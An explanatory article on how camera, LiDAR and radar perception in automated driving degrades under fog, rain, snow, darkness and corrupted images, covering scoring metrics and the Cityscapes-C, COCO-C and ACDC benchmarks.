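# Robustness of object detection and segmentation in driving to weather, darkness and degraded sensors

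## How cars detect what is around them, and how losses are measured

Object detection and segmentation are tasks in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images and other sensor data. An object detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist and labels it by class. A segmentation model assigns a class such as road, pavement or person to every pixel of an image or every point of a laser scan. Automated vehicles and many driver-assistance systems perform these tasks with neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules.

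Robustness is how well a network keeps working when its input gets worse. Fog, rain, snow, darkness, low sun, a dirty lens or a failing sensor can all change the data even when the objects in the scene stay the same. Researchers call such a change a corruption and the original data clean. Corruptions can make a network fail to recognise objects well before a person would. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector, which fails to recognise objects in images with added snow although people can still see them clearly.

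### From one image and one scan to the brake

*Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the station wagon used to record KITTI, a dataset of daytime drives around Karlsruhe in the autumn of 2011. The car carried four cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The camera images were far more detailed than the LiDAR scans but did not contain distances. The LiDAR spun ten times a second and triggered the cameras each time it faced forward, so that image and scan showed the same moment. Each turn produced about 120,000 points, each with three coordinates and a reflectance value.

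To combine the two, software needs to know which pixel each laser point falls on. In KITTI's notation

$$y = P\,R\,T\,x$$

where *x* is the point in the scanner's coordinates, *T* moves it into the camera's coordinates, *R* is a small rotation that aligns the cameras with one another, and *P* projects the result onto the image. The pixel position *y* now has a distance attached to it. If a bump shifts the camera by a degree, *T* is wrong and the distances land on the wrong objects.

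Suppose a cyclist is riding 30 metres ahead. A detector that uses the camera image returns a box, the class "cyclist" and a confidence score, say 0.82. A 3D detector that uses the laser points returns a position, a length, width and height, and a heading. A segmentation network labels the pixels under the wheels as road and those beside them as pavement. Sensor fusion merges these outputs, or the raw data at an earlier stage. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames and estimates where the cyclist is going and how fast. In the last two steps, described in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021), a planner chooses a collision-free path and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake inputs. In this example, the car brakes if its predicted path crosses the cyclist's.

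Losses early in this chain carry through to the later stages, since a tracker has nothing to link if the detector returns no boxes. The same weather that delays detection also lengthens the braking distance by making the road wet or icy.

### What each sensor measures, and what weather takes away

A camera measures the light arriving at each pixel. A network needs the edges, colour and texture in the image to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it has to infer distance. Fog lowers contrast. Low sun or oncoming headlamps can saturate part of the image and erase all detail there. In the dark the camera lengthens its exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Mud, ice or a single drop on the lens can hide the same part of the scene in frame after frame.

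LiDAR emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. The echo of a pulse from an object 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second. Droplets and snowflakes weaken the pulse on the way out and back, and they also return echoes that appear as false points close to the sensor. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which an even layer of dust on the scanner cut its maximum range by 75 per cent, and others in which snow thrown up by a car in front left empty regions in the scan ahead of and behind the test vehicle.

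Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, usually at about 77 gigahertz, and measures an object's speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives radar a range of 200 to 300 metres, against 50 to 150 for LiDAR, but with fewer and less precisely located returns. Metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is almost transparent to it. Dirt or water on the sensor's cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings produce ghost targets, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

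According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, a 77-gigahertz radar signal loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, while common LiDAR light loses about 35 decibels per kilometre at comparable visibility. To detect a car 100 metres away, the signal travels 200 metres there and back. At those rates, about 63 per cent of the radar signal and about 20 per cent of the laser light remains after the round trip, before counting any loss at the target.

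The same survey rates the effect of each condition on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure). A 3 means perception errors up to 30 per cent of the time, and a 4 means errors between 30 and 50 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
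| Dense mist or smoke (under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These are the survey's summary judgements, not results from a single experiment. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) compared all three sensors side by side in a test hall in Ingolstadt, where a white compact SUV drove towards them from 20 metres away. The runs were repeated in dry conditions, in fog with about 8 metres of visibility, and in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, by day and in complete darkness.

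Radar returned many points from the car in every condition, though it also picked up the rain itself, out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, therefore slightly overstates radar's robustness when it describes radar as independent of light and weather. The LiDAR lost much more. It recorded about 14,000 points from the ground in front of it in dry conditions, but only about 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog, partly because a ring of droplets around the sensor blocked its beams. The camera's detector, a network called YOLOv5, gave the car low confidence scores in fog until the car was close. At night, when only the car's own lights were on and nothing lit it from the front, the detector often missed it altogether, even though nearly half the training images showed night scenes.

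Fog this thick and rain this heavy are rare on real roads, and 20 metres is a short range. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the order in which the sensors degrade than for how much each would degrade on an ordinary wet evening.

### Scoring boxes and pixels

To measure such losses, researchers compare a network's output with hand-drawn labels. The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they overlap in 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or about 0.67.

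The box in the example counts as a detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. KITTI's scoring rules, in cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), require 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so the box would pass for a pedestrian but not for a car. The same error in pixels also lowers IoU more for small objects. If the pedestrian were only 20 pixels wide, the same 20-pixel shift would reduce the IoU to zero.

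Average precision (AP) builds on these hits and misses. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Say a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes which, from the most confident to the least, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Going down the list, recall climbs to 0.25 and then 0.5 with precision still at 1. The third box adds nothing. The fourth takes recall to 0.75, with three boxes out of four correct. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

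0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, so the last quarter of the curve adds nothing to average precision (AP). Benchmarks sample the curve differently, and scores from different datasets are not interchangeable. AP also summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, whereas a car runs at one chosen threshold.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes. Many benchmarks also average over thresholds, typically ten IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95, and some papers call the result AP. Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for matching because a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian or bicycle, viewed from above, may not overlap the true box at all. They accept a detection if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and average over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

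Segmentation applies IoU to pixels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, compute for each class

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

over the whole test set, where *TP* counts the pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, *FP* those it wrongly gives to it, and *FN* those it overlooks. The mean over the classes, 19 in their benchmark, is the mIoU.

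Most of the clean images and scans behind these scores come from four datasets, the first of which is KITTI, the Karlsruhe collection described above. Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street images, mostly from German cities. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. nuScenes has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. About 19 per cent of its labelled frames were recorded in rain and about 12 per cent at night. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos uploaded by ordinary drivers in the United States, each tagged by weather and time of day.

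Yu and colleagues used those tags to test how darkness affects detection. They trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images, and it got an AP of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other hours. When they trained it on 30,000 images from the other hours instead, its AP for those hours rose to 25.3. The change in training images recovered only 1.7 of the 7 points lost, which suggests that night images are harder in themselves as well as unfamiliar.

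### Measuring the loss under corruption

Real bad weather is difficult to collect and nobody can film the same street, with the same cars in the same places, both clear and foggy. Many benchmarks therefore add the corruption by computer, at severities that usually run from 1 to 5. Michaelis and colleagues summarise the outcome as mean performance under corruption:

$$mPC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,\,s} P_{c,s}$$

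Here *P* with the indices *c* and *s* is the score, for example AP, on images with corruption *c* at severity *s*. The sum runs over all *n* pairings of a corruption with a severity. With 15 corruptions and 5 severities *n* is 75, and mPC is the plain average of 75 scores. Dividing it by the clean score gives relative performance under corruption:

$$rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN scores 36.4 AP on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so its relative performance under corruption (rPC) is 12.2/36.4, or about 0.33. The ratio needs to be read alongside the AP scores, because a weaker detector that falls from 20 to 12 AP would have a much higher rPC of 0.6 but perform no better on corrupted images.

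The average gives every corruption equal weight, however rare it is on the road, and depends on which corruptions are included. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, warn against directly comparing the scores of camera and LiDAR models under corruption, because testers do not apply camera noise to LiDAR-only models.

Corruptions such as fog arise by chance, or imitate things that do, and are not tailored to a particular detector. An adversarial attack is a change optimised to make a particular network fail, typically by calculating which small changes to the pixels raise its error the most and repeating the step until it fails. The result can be invisible to a person. Corruption scores estimate how a system copes with conditions it will meet in normal use, whereas an attack is a search for the worst case, and a good result on one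 is no evidence about the other.

### From a score to a collision

A detector's average score over thousands of frames can stay high even when it misses the objects that matter most. If 90 of 100 road users are close and 10 are far away, a detector that finds every close one but misses every distant one in the rain still has a recall of 90 per cent. Cordts and colleagues showed a similar effect in segmentation. They coarsened the correct labels by a factor of 32 and scored the result as though a network had produced it. The mean IoU was 75.4, but it fell to 53.7 when they weighted pixels so that small road users counted as much as large ones.

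Scoring rules can leave out distant people. KITTI ignores boxes less than 25 pixels high, or 40 in its easy category. Its cameras spread about 1,400 pixels over roughly 90 degrees, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 25 pixels high at about 47 metres. A car braking hard on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, so at that speed it has to detect people who are too far away to count towards the score.

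Per-frame scores can also overstate the danger, because missing an object in one frame does not necessarily lead to a crash. The nuScenes cameras take 12 pictures a second, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.2 metres between pictures. A tracker can keep estimating an object's position through a short gap, as it must when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van. But misses come in runs, because fog and dirt on the lens persist from one frame to the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in 30 per cent of frames would have about a one in two million chance of missing all 12 frames in a second. During a one-second run of misses, the car travels 14 metres. Per-frame scores don't measure how long these runs last, whether the object was in the car's path, or whether another sensor had found it.

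The engineering body SAE sorts vehicles into levels of automation. At level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises throughout and remains the driver. At level 3, the car drives, but a person has to take over on request. At level 4 (automated driving), the system drives unsupervised within a defined set of conditions. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that General Motors prohibited the use of its level 2 system, Super Cruise, in rain, fog or snow, or on slippery roads, and that a level 4 campus shuttle in Michigan stopped running whenever its wipers had to work continuously.

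The consequences of a given drop in AP therefore depend on the car's level of automation. In a level 2 car, an attentive driver may see a pedestrian the detector misses. A level 4 car cannot rely on a driver, so it has to detect when its own sensors have degraded and then slow down or stop. Sezgin and colleagues built a prototype that monitors sensors for such degradation. It uses quantities like image sharpness and the density of laser points to rate each sensor's current performance as good, moderate or poor. For radar and LiDAR, it gives a separate rating for every two metres of distance.

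## Cityscapes-C and COCO-C: camera models on artificially corrupted images

Cityscapes-C and COCO-C are copies of two standard image collections, with noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions added by software. Michaelis and colleagues released them in 2019 with a third set, Pascal-C, as a common test of how much a camera detector's performance drops when its images get worse. Cityscapes consists of street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs of people, animals, vehicles and household objects.

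### How the test works

The 15 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had built for image classifiers. They form four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

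These corruptions, applied at five severities each, turn the 500 Cityscapes validation images into 37,500 and the 5,000 COCO validation images into 375,000. The ground-truth boxes stay the same.

Researchers who use the benchmark must not train on any of its 15 corruptions. The score is meant to measure how a detector copes with conditions it was not trained on, because nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet. Earlier work had shown that training a network on one kind of distortion does little for its performance on others, so if a team trained on the benchmark's snow effect, its score on snow would mostly measure how well the network had memorised that effect. Michaelis and colleagues supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check that the developers followed this rule.

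### What normally trained detectors lose

Michaelis and colleagues tested standard detectors that had learned from clean images only.

| Test set | Detector | Clean score | Corrupted score (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Cityscapes-C | Mask R-CNN | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31% |

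They attribute the steep fall on Cityscapes to its many small objects. This is plausible, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and a little blur or noise can wipe out most of the usable detail, but they did not test it. Scoring explains part of the gap between Pascal and the other two datasets. Pascal accepts a box at an IoU of 0.5, whereas the others average over thresholds up to 0.95, so a box that a corruption has shifted slightly lowers the score more on those datasets. COCO and Cityscapes are scored the same way, yet the share of performance kept still drops from 50 per cent on COCO to 33 per cent on Cityscapes. Cityscapes also has only 2,975 training images, far fewer than COCO, which may contribute to the drop.

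Performance on corrupted images depended more on a detector's backbone than on the type of detector. The backbone turns the image into a grid of features such as edges and textures, and the head turns those features into boxes and classes. On COCO, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 raised the clean score by 5.0 points, to 41.3, and the corrupted score by 5.2, to 23.4. Keeping ResNet-50 and using the more elaborate head of Cascade Mask R-CNN raised the clean score almost as much, to 41.2, but the corrupted score by only 2.5 points, to 20.7. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a head cannot recover information that the backbone failed to extract.

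Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points with either backbone. The share it kept rose from 50 to 57 per cent with the larger backbone only because it started higher. Blur was an exception to this pattern. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the comparison, kept 65 per cent, but it combined a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, so its result does not show how much each contributed.

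### Why a few wrong pixels can cost more than fog

Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while fog changes every pixel. Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise had a drastic effect on detection despite its small total change to the image. Across the corruptions in Pascal-C, Faster R-CNN tended to keep slightly more of its score under those that changed the pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45).

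The likely reason is that fog preserves local structure. If two neighbouring pixels on either side of a coat's edge have brightness 60 and 100, fog that mixes each equally with a grey of 200 turns them into 130 and 150. Both values change a lot, but the edge remains at half its original strength. By contrast, if impulse noise sets one pixel to 255 in a uniform patch of road with brightness 100, it adds sharp edges that aren't in the scene. The early layers of a network respond to such local differences, so scattered wrong pixels fill the features with false detail.

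Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the size of these changes on COCO. At severity 3, their figures correspond to a typical error of about 62 brightness levels out of 255 for fog and 44 for impulse noise. LPIPS, a measure based on neural-network features, ranks them the other way round, at 0.31 for fog and 0.49 for impulse noise. How much a camera image has changed is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector can still use it.

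### The check on real driving images

Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on real images from BDD100K, the collection of American driving videos. They trained one model on images tagged as clear weather and another on daytime images. Each weather test set had 725 images.

| Training images | Test images | AP | Share of the score in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Clear | 27.8 | |
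| Clear weather | Rainy | 27.6 | 99% |
| Clear weather | Snowy | 23.6 | 85% |
| Daytime | Day | 30.0 | |
| Daytime | Night | 21.5 | 72% |

Michaelis and colleagues warn that many images tagged "rainy" show only wet roads, so the small loss measured in rain is weak evidence of how a detector performs in a downpour. The rainy and clear images also show different streets, so a small difference may come from the scenes rather than the weather. Michaelis and colleagues left out fog because the validation set had only 13 foggy images. The loss at night is larger and agrees with the seven points that Yu and colleagues found on the same collection.

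These losses are much smaller than the two thirds that the same detector lost on Cityscapes-C. The datasets differ, and the benchmark's average also includes noise and blur at strengths that a working car camera would seldom produce. A score of 33 per cent therefore does not predict how well the detector will work on a wet evening. The score is more useful for comparing detectors, provided that detectors that do better on artificial corruptions also do better on real ones. There is some evidence that they do, since adding training images repainted in the style of artworks raised scores both on the corrupted images and in real rain, snow and darkness.

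### Segmentation: similar clean scores, very different losses

Kamann and Rother (2019) ran a similar test for segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They trained networks on clean images and scored them on almost 400,000 corrupted ones, using 19 types of corruption. Most came from ImageNet-C, but they found those not realistic enough and added three of their own: lens blur that grows towards the edge of the image, lens distortion that bends straight lines, and camera noise that is stronger in dark areas than in bright ones.

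The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for three networks. DeepLabv3+, the main subject of the study, appears with its best backbone, Xception-71.

| Images | DeepLabv3+ | PSPNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 34.4 | 67.9 |
| Realistic camera noise | 50.2 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
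| Snow | 18.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Impulse noise | 10.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 |

The noise figures average only the three mildest severities, because noise had such a strong effect, while the others average all five. Even so, DeepLabv3+ scores about six times as high in fog as under impulse noise. Corruptions that destroy fine texture, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, generally lower scores more than blur or changes in brightness and contrast do. Kamann and Rother connect this with research that found image classifiers rely heavily on local texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

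On clean images, PSPNet, DeepLabv3+ and GSCNN score within 2.3 points of one another. In fog, PSPNet scores about 30 points lower than DeepLabv3+. A developer choosing by clean score would pick GSCNN, but it gets only about three fifths of DeepLabv3+'s score under realistic camera noise like that produced at dusk.

Networks can also make dangerous errors when the average loss is small. Realistic lens blur lowers the scores of most of the networks by only about two points, but Kamann and Rother observed that the additional errors occur mainly on distant objects. On Cityscapes, the networks missed people or confused them with riders.

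To tell whether a network loses less or merely starts higher, Kamann and Rother compare its loss with that of a reference network. They call the result relative corruption degradation:

$$rCD_c = \frac{\sum_{s} (D_{s,c} - D_{clean})}{\sum_{s} (D^{ref}_{s,c} - D^{ref}_{clean})}$$

Here *D* is 1 minus the mIoU, *c* is the corruption and *s* is the severity. Averaged over the severities, fog lowers the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ by 14.5 points with the Xception-71 backbone and by 24.6 points with MobileNet-V2, the small reference backbone. The ratio is 14.5/24.6, or about 0.59, so the backbone with the higher clean score also loses less in fog. This was the usual pattern within DeepLabv3+. Among the other networks, the ratio rose slightly with the clean score, so a high clean score is weak evidence of robustness when comparing different designs.

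Tuning a network for clean images can make it less robust to corrupted ones. An automated search designed a component called the Dense Prediction Cell to maximize the clean score. In DeepLabv3+, it raised the clean mIoU from 78.6 to 78.8 but cut the score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 7.3 and under JPEG compression from 40.2 to 32.0. The score in fog barely changed. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search fitted the design too closely to clean data. The effect almost disappeared on ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes on which all the networks scored much lower, so it may not hold on every dataset.

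### What a severity level means

Severity 3 is a program setting, not a physical quantity such as metres of visibility. Becker and Weiss's taxonomy paper shows that Gaussian blur at severity 1 in ImageNet-C distorts an image about as much, in pixel terms, as Gaussian blur at severity 3 in a set made for research on image quality, where severity 1 leaves the image unchanged. Two detectors tested at severity 3 on different image sets may therefore have faced quite different levels of distortion.

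Elastic distortion, one of the 15 standard corruptions, warps the image but leaves the ground-truth boxes where they were, so some of the measured drop in performance comes from misplaced labels. Its severity levels are also out of order, since level 1 distorts COCO images more than level 5 by all three of the paper's measures.

Becker and colleagues sort corruptions by cause and by visible effect, which together give twelve groups. The cause can lie in the environment, the sensor and its optics, the image processing, or the transfer of data through the system. The effects include noise, blur, weather, occlusion and changes in illumination. The distinction between cause and effect matters for blur, for example, because an unfocused lens, a moving car and excessive smoothing in the camera's software can produce similar-looking images. Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, whereas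 poor focus depends on the lens and the distance. A detector that passes a test with Gaussian blur may still fail on motion blur or poor focus.

The COCO-Degradation benchmark contains 59 programs that corrupt images, 16 of which imitate camera and system faults such as a broken sensor or a bad cable. These faults caused abrupt failures unlike those caused by ordinary noise and blur. The measurements show how strongly an image has changed, but not how much harder it is to find a pedestrian in it.

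*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) instead starts from the conditions a car camera faces. The dataset has ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each, filmed through a windscreen in Michigan in April 2026, three of them at night. Aher applied 12 corruptions at five severities to every clip, producing 600 corrupted versions. The corruptions include glare, low light, overexposure and droplets or debris on the lens, which are not among the 15 standard corruptions. Because the data are video, a researcher can compare a detector's output on a clean clip and its corrupted copy frame by frame, and look for long runs of misses that an average over single images hides.

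DRIVE-C has only 43 seconds of clean footage, which is a narrow sample of driving. It also has no labelled boxes or pixels, so it cannot be used to measure AP or mIoU. Instead, it assigns each clip a "sensor health" value, calculated from the type and severity of the corruption. A baseline network estimated this value from the images fairly well for underexposure and motion blur (correlations of 0.77 and 0.73) but failed on sensor noise (−0.16). This failure matters because noise greatly reduces the accuracy of detectors and segmentation networks.

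### Which findings still hold for current detectors

The largest recent comparison is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025). It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations, which include adversarial attacks as well as corruptions. Its main measure for corruptions is the worst case at a given severity:

$$GAM_s = \min_{c} P_{c,s}$$

where *P* is the model's mIoU or mAP under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The difference from an average can be large. A detector that scores 40 under fourteen corruptions and 2 under the fifteenth has an average of about 37 but a worst case of 2. This suits a safety decision better, provided that the worst corruption is one the car can actually meet.

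At severity 3, all the detectors had very low worst-case scores. The comparison adds corruptions that account for scene depth, and the detectors failed almost completely under some of these, notably motion blur and fog, which are realistic driving conditions. However, the detection tests used COCO and Pascal VOC, so they do not measure the failure rate on street scenes. In both detection and segmentation, clean scores have risen faster than robustness over the years. Models that score higher on clean images tend to be more robust, but a large gap remains.

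More familiar averages show how little the basic loss has changed. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a new training method, gives these scores on COCO and COCO-C for detectors trained in the standard way:

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| YOLOv5s | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

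YOLOv8s is clearly more accurate than Faster R-CNN on corrupted images, but it loses as many points from corruption. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019 when they enlarged the backbone. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report that the newer YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11, and the transformer-based RT-DETR, also decline steadily as severity rises.

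Newer results also support the earlier finding that the backbone matters. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, recent detectors such as DINO and Co-DETR were still very fragile when they used the old ResNet-50. Transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to one another, were more robust than most convolutional ones, which build up features from small neighbourhoods. Adding parameters helped only moderately. The 2019 advice to use a more powerful backbone therefore needs qualifying, because the kind of backbone matters more than its number of parameters.

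*Differences in Detection* (2026) found that Mask R-CNN was still "very much affected" by Gaussian noise at severity 3, even with a backbone developed for robustness. The YOLO versions in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) coped best with brightness changes and mild blur, which fits the earlier finding that losing fine texture does the most damage.

Most of the main segmentation analysis in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses ADE20K, a dataset of general scenes. Worst-case scores on ADE20K correlate only weakly with those on Cityscapes, so a model that ranks well on general scenes may not rank well on streets. However, the paper reports that average scores under artificial corruptions closely track scores on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

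A car also cannot rely on the detector's own confidence to reveal a bad image. The paper on self-aware detection tested how well various signals separate corrupted images from clean ones. The measure is the chance that a signal ranks a random corrupted image as more suspect than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best confidence signal reached only 53 per cent at severity 1 and 78 per cent at severity 5. A strongly corrupted image may produce no detections, which is also the correct output for an empty road. A separate monitor, trained to recognise degraded images from the features of YOLOv10, reached 89 per cent at severity 1 and 97 per cent at severity 5. The monitor detects that the image has changed but does not show whether the detector has missed anyone.

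## ACDC: segmentation in real fog, night, rain and snow

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 4,006 street images taken in real fog, darkness, rain and snow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) released it to train and test segmentation networks, and used the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Because the conditions are real, ACDC can also be used to check benchmarks that add corruptions by software.

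### Recording the same street twice

The team drove around Switzerland for several days, mainly in towns but also on motorways and country roads, with a GoPro camera filming 30 frames a second. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, so the fog drives, for example, took place by day without rain or snow. The team then kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, so ACDC scores measure performance in pronounced bad weather rather than ordinary damp weather.

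For every drive in bad conditions, the team drove the same route in clear daylight, and a program paired the frames by GPS position. It looked for the pairing of the whole route that minimized the total distance between paired positions while keeping the pairs in driving order. If each frame were matched separately to the nearest one, then where a route passes the same junction twice, the match could come from the wrong pass and face another way.

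Sakaridis and colleagues selected 1,000 images each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night. They split these into 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and keep the test labels private. No place appears in more than one set, so a network cannot score well by memorizing streets. However, several days of driving can include only a few separate spells of fog or snow, so the 500 test images per condition are less varied than 500 independent images would be.

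The extended version of ACDC also counts the matched clear-weather images, for a total of 8,012. It adds labels to 1,503 of the clear-weather images. It also labels individual objects separately, so researchers can test object detectors as well.

### Labelling what the image barely shows

Annotators labelled each image in two stages. In the first, they used only the bad-weather image and left blank every pixel they could not classify with certainty. In the second, they filled gaps and corrected mistakes using the matched clear-weather image and the video the bad-weather image came from. In one snowy scene, they left an area at the lower right blank in the first stage, then saw from the clear-weather image that it was road.

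The matched image helped annotators label roads, kerbs and buildings, which stay in place between drives. For moving objects such as pedestrians, they had only the neighbouring video frames to help. Pixels that remained unclear after both stages have no label and do not count in any score, so the test leaves out the hardest parts of the images. Annotation took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set.

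The two stages also produce a mask that marks a pixel as "invalid" if its label changed between the first stage and the second, and "valid" otherwise. The invalid pixels are roughly those that a careful person could not identify from the image alone. Most still have a correct label because of the second stage.

### Rewarding a network for being unsure

Sakaridis and colleagues use the mask to score confidence as well as accuracy. The network outputs a class and a confidence between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At a given threshold, pixels with lower confidence count as the network's "don't know" answers. The uncertainty-aware IoU for a class is

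$$UIoU = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* mean the same as in ordinary IoU. *TI* counts the don't-knows on invalid pixels, where doubt is justified, and *FI* those on valid pixels, where it is not. Averaging over many thresholds gives the final score, AUIoU.

Suppose a person covers 100 pixels, of which 60 are clear and 40 lie in deep shadow. A network labels 55 of the clear pixels and 10 of the dark ones correctly and makes no false detections, so its IoU is 0.65. If it marks exactly the 40 dark pixels as uncertain, its UIoU is (55 + 40)/100 = 0.95. If it also marks 20 clear pixels that it had labelled correctly, the score drops to (35 + 40)/100 = 0.75. Marking all 100 pixels as uncertain gives 0.40.

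Networks did poorly on this test. When Sakaridis and colleagues used DeepLabv3+'s class probabilities as confidence, it scored 67.8 over all conditions, lower than the 70.0 it scored with confidence set to the maximum everywhere. With the true mask as confidence, it would have scored 73.3. The possible gain from the true mask was largest at night, at 7.9 points, compared with 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in rain and snow. Part of the night-time loss therefore came from areas that people could not identify in the image either. A driver at the scene might still have seen more than the GoPro recorded, because its 8-bit images hold a narrow range of brightness.

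Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Semantic Prism* (2026) adds a separate risk estimate to a network trained on Cityscapes. On ACDC's validation images, this estimate ranks a misclassified pixel as riskier than a correctly classified one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary class probabilities. It still assigns a low risk to some confident errors.

### Scores with and without bad-weather labels

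The table gives mIoU on the ACDC test images for three networks, first trained only on Cityscapes and then on all four ACDC conditions.

| Network | Training labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
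| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

The last column pools the pixels of all conditions before computing IoU, so it is not the average of the other four.

HRNet trained only on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC. Of the three networks, it scores lowest on ACDC when trained without ACDC labels and highest when trained with them. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to Cityscapes, and tested this by training it on both datasets together. It then scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images to its training did not reduce its accuracy in good weather.

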